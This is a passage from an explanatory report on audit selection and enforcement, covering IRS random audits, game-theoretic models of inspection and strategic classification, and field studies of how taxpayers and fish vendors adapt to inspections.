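Shaw reports in *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds* that Alan Plumley, an IRS researcher, raised practical objections. He said that the IRS needs unbiased estimates for individual lines of the return more than for the total, and that the simulation didn't account for some audits costing far more than others. He thought it might be cheaper to do more random audits. Ordinary audits would probably also have to become broader, since one that checks a single credit can't show whether the rest of the return is right. Henderson agreed that costs matter but replied that putting the budget first could lead the IRS to stop auditing some income groups despite misreporting in those groups.

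### What random audits cost

In the simulation, random selection found less than a third as much tax as choosing the highest predictions. It also led to about 17 more fruitless audits per 100, counting any adjustment below $200 as no change. If 4,000 people were audited at random, more than 2,100 would go through a detailed examination that resulted in no change. Henderson and colleagues note that such audits can reduce people's later compliance.

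A small random sample can still be worthwhile. In the first section's example, a benefits agency carried out 5,000 investigations with a hit rate of 16 percent and could not tell how many wrong claims it had missed. Suppose it used 500 of those investigations on people chosen at random from all 100,000 claimants. It would find about 10 wrong claims among them instead of 80, and investigate 70 more honest people. The loss would be smaller if the random cases replaced only its weakest flags. But the agency would learn that the total number of wrong claims was probably between 800 and 3,200. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out 10,000 missed claims.

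The IRS has been collecting less of this information. GAO's *Tax Gap* lists random samples of about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Some of the early decline came from combining several years of data, but the IRS attributes the cuts since 2016 to declining resources. Plumley pointed out that ordinary audits had fallen too, so random audits had become a larger share of the total. That strengthens the case for cutting random audits further if revenue comes first, although the estimates were already getting worse.

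The sample has also become less random, because an AI model now helps choose it. Of the 4,000 returns, 2,500 are ones on which the model predicts a large change in tax. The other 1,500 come from a draw that could select any taxpayer but favours returns that might reveal new kinds of noncompliance. The new design should provide more information about high earners, but it includes fewer than 500 EITC returns a year, down from more than 2,500. The IRS dropped its old sampling method after tax year 2019, before evaluating the new one. In May 2025, officials told GAO that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

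Staff cuts may have caused further delays. The division whose examiners carry out the random audits started no new examinations from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, according to TIGTA findings reported by Taxgirl (2026), though it is unclear whether the pause covered random audits. The tax gap update due in autumn 2025 is also late, Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are, but Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, wants them published on schedule. The latest projections still rely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016.

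To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring ways to add results from ordinary audits to its estimates. This could make the estimates more precise, but ordinary audits cover returns the agency already suspected. Unless it can correct for how it chose those returns, it will bring selective labels into the data it collects to avoid them.

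## What does theory predict when people know they may be inspected?

In theory, an agency can stop almost all cheating by committing in advance to inspect enough people, but its inspections will then find almost nothing. If managers judge the programme by its hit rate or yield, they will cut it back and the cheating will return.

Most of the feedback loops in the previous section would form even if nobody reacted to being watched. Game theorists and computer scientists have built models of how people react. Most of these models assume that people know the rules, weigh what they could gain or lose, and face accurate audits.

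### The inspection game

In the simplest model, the inspection game, a taxpayer chooses whether to cheat and an authority chooses whether to inspect. Suppose cheating gains the taxpayer 1,000 if nobody inspects and costs the taxpayer 4,000 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the authority 200 and recovers 2,000 if the taxpayer has cheated.

If the tax authority never inspected, every taxpayer would cheat, and the authority would gain by inspecting. If it inspected everyone, nobody would cheat, and the inspections would waste money. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone, the authority inspects with some probability and taxpayers cheat with some probability.

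Let *y* be the share of taxpayers the authority inspects. Cheating brings a taxpayer 1,000(1 − *y*) − 4,000*y* on average, which is zero when *y* is 20 percent. Let *x* be the share who cheat. An inspection brings the authority 2,000*x* − 200 on average, which is zero when *x* is 10 percent. So the authority inspects 20 percent of taxpayers, and 10 percent of all taxpayers cheat. At any other rates, one side would want to change.

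Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general solution:

inspection rate = *g*/*P* and cheating rate = *k*/*r*,

where *g* is the gain from undetected cheating, *P* is how much worse off a cheat is when caught than when not, *k* is the cost of an inspection and *r* is what it recovers from a cheat. In the example *P* is 5,000, because a caught cheat ends up 4,000 down instead of 1,000 up.

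The penalty appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If a caught cheat lost 9,000 instead of 4,000, *P* would be 10,000 and the inspection rate would fall to 10 percent, but 10 percent of taxpayers would still cheat. The heavier penalty deters cheating at first, so inspections no longer cover their cost. The authority then inspects less, and cheating rises until an inspection just covers its cost again. Halving the cost of an inspection to 100, however, would cut cheating to 5 percent.

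Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties do matter if citizens and inspectors copy others who did better instead of reasoning perfectly. In very large populations, cheating and inspection rise and fall in a cycle around the same equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually pushes the cycle to an extreme, and heavy penalties make it more likely that cheating dies out. Penalties barely larger than the gain from cheating also work well, while moderate ones do worst. Once cheating dies out in this model, it can't come back, because there is nobody left to copy. Real taxpayers can start cheating without anyone to copy, so the result only weakly supports heavy penalties.

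Their result for scarce inspectors is more worrying. When there are very few inspectors per citizen, the outcome depends not on the penalty but on whether the initial level of cheating is above or below *k*/*r*. If it is below, everyone ends up cheating, probably because inspectors who rarely find a cheat soon copy colleagues who have stopped inspecting, and citizens then learn that cheating is safe.

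### What commitment changes

The authority does better if it can announce an inspection rate and stick to it. At 21 percent, a taxpayer who cheats loses 50 on average (1,000 − 5,000 × 0.21 = −50), so a rational taxpayer doesn't cheat. The table compares the two outcomes for 1,000 taxpayers, assuming that each taxpayer who cheats initially costs the treasury 1,000 in tax.

| | Equilibrium without commitment | Commitment to 21% |
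|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 200 | 210 |
| People who cheat | 100 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 0% |
| Tax lost to cheating | 100,000 | 0 |
| Money recovered | 40,000 | 0 |
| Cost of inspections | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| Net loss to the treasury | 100,000 | 42,000 |

Committing to inspections saves the treasury 58,000, but by the usual measures the programme looks like a failure because it spends 42,000 and finds nothing. Once taxpayers have decided to be honest, each inspection taken by itself wastes money, so that commitment is hard to keep. A selection system trained to maximise yield has the same weakness. Its new data would contain no cheats, so the system would give the agency no reason to continue the inspections that keep people honest.

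Game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies it for an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would use in equilibrium, the other side obeys the law for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector is better off.

The limit on this promise matters when people can count visits. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and a firm gains 1 from breaking the rules undetected and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector visits in the first month, the firm can safely cheat in the second. Von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-three chance of visiting in the first month. Cheating in that month then brings the firm 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also brings 1/3, because there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector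 will have no visit left for the second month. Commitment removes the cheating in the first month but can't prevent it after the inspector has used the only visit.

### Changing the features a system looks at

In the inspection game, all taxpayers look alike to the authority. A selection system distinguishes them by their features, some of which they can change. Strategic classification is the theory of how to design a classifier when people change their features in response to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out this theory in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

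The agency moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 to cases it passes and −1 to cases it flags. A person with features *x* then chooses the features *y* that maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c* is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Turning a flag into a pass is worth 2, so people do it whenever it costs them less than 2. The agency wants to classify people by their original features, and has to choose *f* with this response in mind.

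For example, suppose a tax office wants to flag firms with profit margins of 10 percent or less. Avoiding a flag is worth 2 to a firm, and each percentage point it adds to its apparent margin costs 0.5, so a firm will add up to 4 points. If the cut-off is 10 percent, any firm with a true margin above 6 percent can get past it. If the office raises the cut-off to 14 percent, only firms with true margins above 10 percent can get past it, so the office classifies every firm correctly. But firms with margins between 10 and 14 percent now have to pay to look better than they are, even though the office never wanted to flag them.

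Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal classifier for some kinds of cost, including the one in this example. For costs in general, finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, so *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers classifiers that are only locally optimal. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when its assumptions about the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong. The team used real reviews but modelled how the spammers would respond.

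### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction covers any case in which using a model changes the data it is applied to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows that strategic classification is a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the broader theory assumes the data shift smoothly as the model changes, instead of requiring knowledge of what people want or how hard it is for them to change.

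Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on a case *Z*. Loss usually means prediction error, but it can be any cost. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

- A performatively stable model *θ*ₛ minimises the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over all *θ*, with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).
- A performatively optimal model *θ*ₒ minimises the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over all *θ*, with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

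In symbols,

*θ*ₛ = argmin over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], *Z* ~ *D*(*θ*ₛ)

*θ*ₒ = argmin over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], *Z* ~ *D*(*θ*).

Stable and optimal models differ only in the data used to compare them with alternatives. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. To find an optimal model, the agency has to compare each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

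Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening when the model predicts 50 percent, and that every extra 10 points in the prediction add 2 points to the true chance. If the model predicts 70 percent, the event happens 74 percent of the time. If it is then retrained to predict 74 percent, the event happens 74.8 percent of the time. Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, which predicts 75 percent and matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts about 83 percent, although the event then happens only 77 percent of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict.

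The inspection game fits the same framework if *θ* is the inspection rate and the loss is the treasury's net loss. The equilibrium rate of 20 percent is stable as long as 10 percent of taxpayers cheat. A rate just above 20 percent deters all cheating and is almost optimal, but it is not stable. If an agency inspected 21 percent of taxpayers for a year and retrained on the data, it would find no cheating and stop inspecting. Everyone would cheat the following year, and after retraining again, the agency would inspect everyone.

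Retraining fails to settle here because a tiny change in the inspection rate can change everybody's behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does settle on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and the data don't react too sharply. They measure the reaction by requiring that

distance between *D*(*θ*) and *D*(*θ*′) ≤ *ε* × distance between *θ* and *θ*′

for a small enough *ε*. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier convergence results rely on this condition. It may be reasonable when people differ a lot, since they will not all change their minds at the same inspection rate.

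### Audits as a price on faking

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the agency's only tool is the classifier. If a feature is easy to fake, the agency has to give it less weight or drop it, which hurts honest people whom the feature would have helped. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the agency also check whether features are true. An audit adds to the price of faking a feature:

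price of faking = cost of the fake + chance of detection × loss if caught.

Their example is a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can raise their income or fake it, can earn the credential but not forge it, and can only fake the assets. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant. An applicant caught faking loses that 1 and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. The table shows what each route to acceptance costs an applicant who has just missed the cut-off.

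| Route to acceptance | Cost without audits | Price at 5% detection | Price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes the assets when the detection rate is 5 percent but earns the credential when it is 40 percent. The lender could have got the same result with fewer audits, because faking assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a detection rate of 20 percent is enough to cancel that advantage (0.2 × 2 = 0.4). For income, 15 percent is enough.

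Audits encourage applicants to improve only if an honest way to qualify is worth the effort. If raising income and earning the credential both take more effort than acceptance is worth, an applicant deterred from lying gives up instead. A welfare agency should therefore not expect audits to turn false claims into valid ones, since many people who don't qualify for a benefit have no honest way to qualify.

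### How much to audit, and how hard to punish

More auditing isn't always better, because audits sometimes wrongly find honest people guilty of faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that accuracy is normally highest at the lowest level of auditing that deters faking. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 70 percent of applicants qualify and the rest can get in only by faking. Faking costs 0.2, acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught costs 4. An audit programme that catches a share *p* of fakers also wrongly rejects and penalises 0.3*p* of the qualified applicants.

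| Share of fakers caught | Correct decisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | Every unqualified applicant fakes and gets in |
| 19% | 71.7% | They still fake, but audits catch some |
| 20% | 95.8% | Faking stops |
| 50% | 89.5% | Audits wrongly reject more qualified applicants |
| 80% | 83.2% | The same, on a larger scale |
| 90% | 30.0% | Qualified applicants stop applying |

Almost all the benefit comes from raising the audit rate from 19 to 20 percent. Above that, there are no fakers left to deter, and extra audits harm only honest people. A real population would change less abruptly, because people differ in how much they would lose if caught, and any single audit rate deters only those with the most to lose. Deterring the last few may not be worth the extra audits, so some remaining fraud doesn't prove that an audit programme has failed.

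An agency can also deter people with heavier penalties instead of more detection. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so catching 20 percent of fakers when each loses 4 deters as much as catching 8 percent when each loses 10. An agency that commits to its audit rate can therefore prevent faking with fewer audits if the penalty is heavier. In the inspection game without commitment, a heavier penalty also reduced inspections, but 10 percent of taxpayers still cheated.

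In the example, the first policy wrongly punishes 6 percent of qualified applicants, while the second wrongly punishes 2.4 percent, but much more harshly. If the harm to each applicant grows with the square of the loss, the second policy does two and a half times as much harm in total. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that doesn't bear this harm will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and little detection, while a planner who counts the harm will choose a milder penalty and more detection. When faking becomes more tempting, that planner should detect more of it and leave the penalty unchanged. The Dutch benefits agency did nearly the opposite when it took away a family's whole benefit over a small mistake.

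Deciding which features to audit can also be hard. If people can fake either of two features, auditing only one may lead them to fake the other, so the agency must audit both to deter any faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general when the agency has a fixed number of audits and many such features. The problem becomes manageable if the agency can buy as many audits as it wants at a set price, but few agencies can do that.

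### Designing for the worst equilibrium

When faking and honesty are equally attractive, a designer has to assume which one people will choose. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that people act in their own interest and that, if this allows several outcomes, the agency gets the one that hurts it most.

In their model, each person has a true type, such as a level of need, and the agency pays more to higher types. People may report a type that isn't theirs. The agency announces an audit rate for each type that people can report, and an audit always exposes a lie. Someone who falsely reports type *k* can expect

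payment for *k* − audit rate for *k* × penalty for *k*.

The best amount a liar can expect is the same whatever their true type, while honest people get the payment for their own type. People therefore lie if their honest payment is below that amount and tell the truth if it is above, so the lowest types misreport.

Suppose that a benefit pays 100, 200 or 300, depending on what a person is entitled to. The penalties for a false claim are 200, 300 and 400 respectively, deducted from the person's true entitlement, so anyone caught loses 100 overall. If the agency audits 20 percent of claims for 200 and 40 percent of claims for 300, either false claim brings 140 on average, so only people entitled to 100 will lie. To make everyone honest, the agency has to audit slightly more than a third of claims for 200 and slightly more than half of claims for 300. It never needs to audit claims for 100,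 because nobody gains by making one falsely.

An agency that plans for the worst assumes that people who are indifferent between lying and honesty will lie, so it should audit slightly more often than the rate that makes them indifferent. Das and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, in which low types are indifferent when the agency audits exactly a quarter of high claims. Just above a quarter, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is nearly 1.875. At exactly a quarter, the low types might all lie, which would reduce the payoff to 0.25. No audit rate is optimal, because the agency can always save a little by moving closer to a quarter without reaching it. In practice, an agency that isn't sure of people's costs should leave a safety margin.

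Full honesty isn't always worth the cost of the audits needed to ensure it. In simulations, Das and colleagues found that when most people qualify for the highest payment, the agency does best by letting everyone claim it.

Das and colleagues prove that an agency gains nothing by looking at the claims before setting its audit rates, provided it pays a set cost per audit and penalties don't rise faster, in proportion, than payments. Under these conditions, for instance, it wouldn't help to threaten to audit everyone if suspiciously many people claimed the top payment. In the example, moving from a claim of 200 to one of 300 raises the payment by 50 percent and the penalty by 33 percent, so the penalty condition holds. It would fail if the penalty for a false claim of 300 were 600.

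People respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, so an adaptive policy can't produce any behaviour that some fixed set of rates couldn't also produce. Its only possible advantage is ruling out bad outcomes when several outcomes are possible. If penalties rise no faster than payments, one of the best outcomes is always a simple one, in which everyone below some type makes the same false claim and everyone else is honest. But a fixed policy can also make that the only possible outcome by adjusting its rates very slightly. If penalties rise faster, the best outcome may be more complicated, and the proof no longer applies.

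With a fixed number of audits, an agency has to adapt to some extent, because each extra claim lowers the chance that it audits the others. If the number of audits is small, widespread false claiming can therefore sustain itself. In the example, if the agency can audit no more than 25 claimants in 100, everyone claiming 300 is an equilibrium however it allocates the audits, because the many false claims keep each liar's risk of being audited low.

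### When people can fake the data used for targeting

Selection systems often rely on what people report about themselves. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) shows how this can undermine targeting. Suppose a tax authority audits ordinary firms if they report profits below €100,000, but audits research firms only if they report less than €60,000. An ordinary firm that earned €150,000 could call itself a research firm, report €60,000 and avoid an audit.

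To stop this, the authority has to check whether firms that report between €60,000 and €100,000 and call themselves research firms really are. Each check costs less than a profit audit, but the checks use up some of the money that better targeting was supposed to save. Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that an authority can do worse by targeting audits with data it doesn't verify than by ignoring the data. An evaluation on old returns could miss the problem if firms filed them before the data affected anyone's chance of an audit.

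### Do the assumptions hold?

The 2026 models all assume that the agency announces its audit policy and keeps to it. People who don't know the audit rate respond to their estimate of it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider people who underestimate a hidden rate, and find that secrecy then weakens deterrence. By the same logic, secrecy would strengthen deterrence if people overestimated the rate.

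An agency can publish how often it audits without revealing when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports to a regulator in 12 rounds, four of which the regulator audits. When the company knew which four, it reported honestly in those and exaggerated in the rest, so the audits found no discrepancy. This strategy stopped working when the regulator chose the rounds at random and kept the choice private. [Should people be told how they are selected?] discusses how much else an agency should disclose.

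Rationality is the weakest of the three assumptions. Around 2014 the IRS was auditing about 0.6 percent of individual returns. At that rate, the inspection game predicts that everyone who can cheat will do so unless those caught lose more than 150 times what they would gain by cheating, and ordinary tax penalties are far smaller than that. Yet about half of the random audits that Henderson and colleagues used found no adjustment of $200 or more. Some people are probably honest on principle, some may overestimate the risk, and many have employers who report their income to the IRS. The models therefore predict the direction in which behaviour will move better than they predict how much fraud an agency should expect.

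Real audits are also less accurate than those in most of the models. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes an inspection game in which inspecting a cheat uncovers the cheating only with some probability. In the example at the start of this section, if that probability is one half, the authority has to inspect 40 percent of taxpayers instead of 20 percent to make cheating unattractive. If it is below one fifth, even inspecting everyone would not be enough.

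Mistakes against honest people weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty less rewarding. Let *λ* be the chance that an inspection catches a cheat and *α* the chance that it wrongly punishes an honest person, who then loses 5,000. Honesty is the better choice when

*y*(*λ* − *α*) × 5,000 ≥ 1,000.

With *λ* at 80 percent and *α* at 30 percent, the authority again has to inspect 40 percent of taxpayers. If *λ* and *α* are equal, no number of inspections will deter anyone. An agency that stops payments whenever a claimant fails to answer a letter risks bringing the two chances closer together, because honest people miss letters too.

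## How do taxpayers and traders adapt to enforcement in practice?

Some people file more honestly after an audit. Others hide what they are doing, move it to where nobody checks, stay just below the size at which audits become likely, or pass the penalty to someone else. In an unusually detailed field experiment, inspections in Chilean fish markets clearly reduced open sales of a banned fish. The effect on total sales was less certain, because some vendors disguised the fish and kept selling it.

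Of the main studies, only the one on Norwegian wage earners definitely involves AI selection. Finland's tax authority also picks firms by risk, but it keeps its rules confidential, so it is unclear whether it uses AI. The other studies, on fish inspectors, a fixed limit on company size and speed cameras, show how people react to enforcement in general. People may well react to selection systems in similar ways, but these studies don't test that.

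### Filing more honestly

Norwegian employees receive a tax return that the tax authority has already filled in with data from employers, banks and others. They can add their own deductions, which are harder to check. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened after the authority audited some of these claims.

For the 2013 tax year, the authority audited 15,000 people chosen at random from about 300,000 who had added large deductions. It used the results to train a machine-learning model on around 50 characteristics of each taxpayer. The next year, it scored everyone with large deductions and audited about 6,500 people with scores above a cut-off. People just above the cut-off closely resembled people just below it, so comparing their later returns shows the effect of an audit.

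People who claim unusually large deductions one year tend to claim less the next, so comparing the same people before and after an audit would have been misleading. Among people left out of the random audit, the average deduction claimed fell from about NOK 49,000 to NOK 36,000 in a year. The table shows how much further it fell for people the authority audited.

| | Random audits, 2013 | Audits just above the risk cut-off, 2014 |
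|---|---|---|
| Share of audited people whose deductions the authority corrected | 20% | 63% |
| Extra fall in deductions the following year | NOK 2,135 | NOK 10,858 |
| Fall as a share of the correction, among people corrected | 47% | 45% |

The risk-based audits had five times the effect mainly because they led to more and larger corrections. Most people whose claims the authority accepted never learned of the audit, so they had nothing to react to. For each krone corrected, people responded about equally in both groups. Better selection can therefore find more errors now and improve later compliance.

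These taxpayers were adapting to being corrected, not to the model. They could hardly have known their scores, and the authority set the cut-off based on how many audits it could carry out. Lower claims are also not necessarily more honest, since some people may have given up deductions they were entitled to.

The later effect is large enough to change how many audits are worth doing. At a risk score of 0.8, Løyland and colleagues estimate that an audit brought in NOK 5,709 in tax over three years, nearly half of it from later returns. The audit cost the authority about NOK 1,330. By that measure, audits would pay for themselves down to a score between 0.2 and 0.4, but the authority's lowest cut-off was 0.82. The calculation leaves out the taxpayer's time and worry. Including them would justify a higher cut-off.

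A flag can't have this effect if nobody follows it up. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that the tax authority checked few of the value-added tax returns that its machine-learning models had flagged.

*How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) compared audited small and medium-sized firms in Finland with unaudited ones that had looked similar for four years. After an audit, reported profits rose by 12 percent relative to the comparison firms and stayed higher throughout the five-year follow-up. Most of the rise came from firms where auditors had found something wrong. Later returns brought in about €9,000 more tax per firm, on top of the €24,000 the average audit uncovered.

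Bankruptcies also rose by 39 percent, relative to a rate of 4.6 percent among the comparison firms. The whole increase came from noncompliant firms, some of which may have survived only by evading tax. Harju and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, because honest competitors can gain their business. However, the tax authority may have known about problems missing from the economists' data, and a firm already in trouble might have failed without an audit.

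Audits don't always improve compliance. Løyland and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gemmell and Ratto in which people found noncompliant in random audits later complied more, while those found compliant later complied less. One explanation is that some of the second group had been cheating and learned that auditors could miss it. Another is the bomb-crater effect, in which people think a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first. Harju and colleagues cite a study in which companies reduced their tax more aggressively for a time after an audit.

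### Hiding: the Chilean fish market experiment

Inspectors can teach traders the same lesson when they visit a market and miss the illegal fish in a cooler. Chile bans sales of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fish service to test ways of enforcing the ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

Vendors sell hake in outdoor markets and move between neighbourhoods in fixed groups called circuits, typically returning to each market twice a week. The economists randomly assigned 83 of the experiment's 106 circuits to inspections and the other 23 to none. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

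They also randomised the schedule and frequency of inspections. In 39 circuits, inspectors followed a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, while in the other 44 the days varied. Separately, 34 circuits got two visits a week and 49 got one. In some areas, including some without inspections, the fish service also ran a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban.

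The economists trained 29 undercover shoppers to find out what vendors did when no inspector was watching. Most were women in their forties, like the markets' typical customers. They made about 900 visits that month and asked for hake even when none was on display. Nobody told them which circuits were in which group.

Sales fell during the month even in markets with neither inspections nor the campaign. Inspections alone cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by a further 17.8 percentage points. When the economists counted hake in any form, the estimated reduction was 13.0 points, with a standard error of 8.9, so the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 30 points to a small increase.

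The two figures differ because some vendors hid the fish or put it on ice and claimed it was from August, before the ban. Frozen hake was also illegal in September, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh. In the inspected circuits, 7.2 percent of vendors sold supposedly frozen hake and 3.2 percent sold hidden hake. In uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit, no vendors did either.

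The next table shows how the design of the inspections changed their effect on hake in any form. The estimates combine circuits with and without the consumer campaign.

| Type of inspection | Change in share of stalls selling hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 points | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 points | 9.0 |

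Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones. If the schedule made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The advantage of fewer visits is much less certain, since chance alone would produce one that large 28 percent of the time.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's explanation for why extra visits might backfire is that each visit teaches a vendor two things. It suggests that inspectors will come again, which discourages selling, but it also shows the vendor what they overlook. Let *v* be the profit from selling hake, *F* the fine, *q* the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, *c* the cost of hiding the fish and *g* the chance that hiding it avoids a fine during a visit. Then

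gain from selling openly = *v* − *qF*

gain from selling hidden fish = *v* − *q*(1 − *g*)*F* − *c*.

In an invented example, the profit is $50, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $10. At first, the vendor puts the chance of a visit at 30 percent and knows little about hiding, so *g*, the chance that hiding avoids the fine during a visit, is only 10 percent. Selling openly would lose $10 on average and selling hidden fish would lose $14, so the vendor obeys the ban. After several visits, the vendor thinks another is more likely, at 40 percent, but *g* has risen to 60 percent. Selling openly would now lose $30 on average, but selling hidden fish would gain $8, so the vendor goes back to selling hake.

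The pattern over time fits this account. Hiding and freezing were unusual at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas did one or the other, and after a fourth visit nearly all did. Inspectors who visit twice a week reach the fourth visit in half the time it takes with weekly visits.

Still, this is weak evidence for inspecting less. The economists had not specified their tests of learning in advance, and the experiment lasted only a month. In their own simulation, frequent inspections work better in the long run, because vendors can hide only so well. Closing the loophole might also work better than cutting visits. If inspectors had searched coolers and fined people for frozen hake, vendors would have learned less from each extra visit about how to escape.

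The consumer campaign alone reduced sales of hake in any form by 13.1 points, about as much as inspections alone. Vendors exposed only to the campaign did not freeze or hide any fish, since hiding it from customers who no longer wanted it would have been pointless. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

A longer study can find that an early success has disappeared. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor nurses and penalise those who neglected their duties. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

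### Moving to what nobody checks

Some Chilean vendors could sell their fish on another day instead of hiding it. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, and more likely to close the stall at markets that inspectors had visited. This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparisons, because the fish service chose which markets within a circuit to inspect, partly for convenience.

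A taxpayer can make a similar move within a single tax return. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe a 2017 study by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal of firms in Ecuador. When the tax authority told firms it had better information on their revenue, they reported more revenue but also higher costs, so their total tax payments didn't change. For example, a firm that had declared sales of $100,000 and costs of $90,000 might raise its declared sales to $130,000 and its declared costs to $120,000, which would leave its declared profit at $10,000.

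The Ecuadorian evidence suggests that a risk score like Senegal's, which relies heavily on discrepancies in declared sales, could work well in its first year and then lose much of its value unless the authority can also check costs. An evaluation that counted only corrected sales would not detect this loss.

A recent Norwegian case may be another example. Hole (2026) reports in *Skatteetaten gjorde tusenvis av kontroller. Dette avslørte de* that thousands of targeted checks uncovered about NOK 2.4 billion in wrong deductions, worth more than NOK 500 million in tax. The tax authority looked especially at returns for earlier years that people had resubmitted after the filing deadline. It is unclear whether people resubmitted them then because they expected fewer checks, and whether a model selected the returns.

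### Staying below a threshold

A fixed rule about who gets audited makes it easy for people to see how to lower their chance of an audit. In 2004, the IRS sharply increased its audits of corporations with at least $10 million in assets. The gap in audit rates between companies just above and just below that limit grew from 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, found that companies near the limit began reporting about $500,000 less in assets, a drop of roughly 5 percent. Economists call this bunching because an unusually large number of companies end up just below the limit.

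Reporting fewer assets doesn't directly reduce a company's tax, so companies were probably avoiding something that began at $10 million. That could have been audits or a detailed new form explaining differences between the profits in a company's accounts and on its tax return. To tell the two apart, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on the profits. These companies had to file the form from 2006 but did not bunch below $10 million. Ordinary corporations also bunched more in years when the gap in audit rates across the threshold was larger. The comparison with S corporations is imperfect because the IRS audits them much less and they may respond differently.

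Companies just below the limit did not seem to use more aggressive methods to reduce their tax. Some may only have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit. But the effect lasted, and companies that were below the limit before 2004 later had about $1 million less in assets than S corporations of similar size. The IRS's newer AI model for corporations also starts at $10 million, so companies that stay below the limit avoid it.

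Firms don't always bunch below a threshold. DeBacker and colleagues cite studies showing that Spanish firms bunched below a revenue limit of €6 million, while Jamaican firms did not bunch below a sales limit of J$500 million. They suggest the difference may depend on how much audit rates change at the limit. In Finland, reported revenue and labour costs both rose after audits, which suggests that some firms had understated both, perhaps to look too small to be worth auditing. Officials respond to the same kind of incentive when they split a public contract into parts that each fall below a limit (see the next section).

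Løyland and colleagues found no bunching below Norway's risk cut-off. Staying just under a cut-off is much harder when the score combines almost fifty characteristics than when the cut-off is a published asset limit, especially if it also depends on staffing. This supports keeping some details secret, though a later section discusses a Kenyan experiment on disclosing the rules.

### Passing liability to someone else

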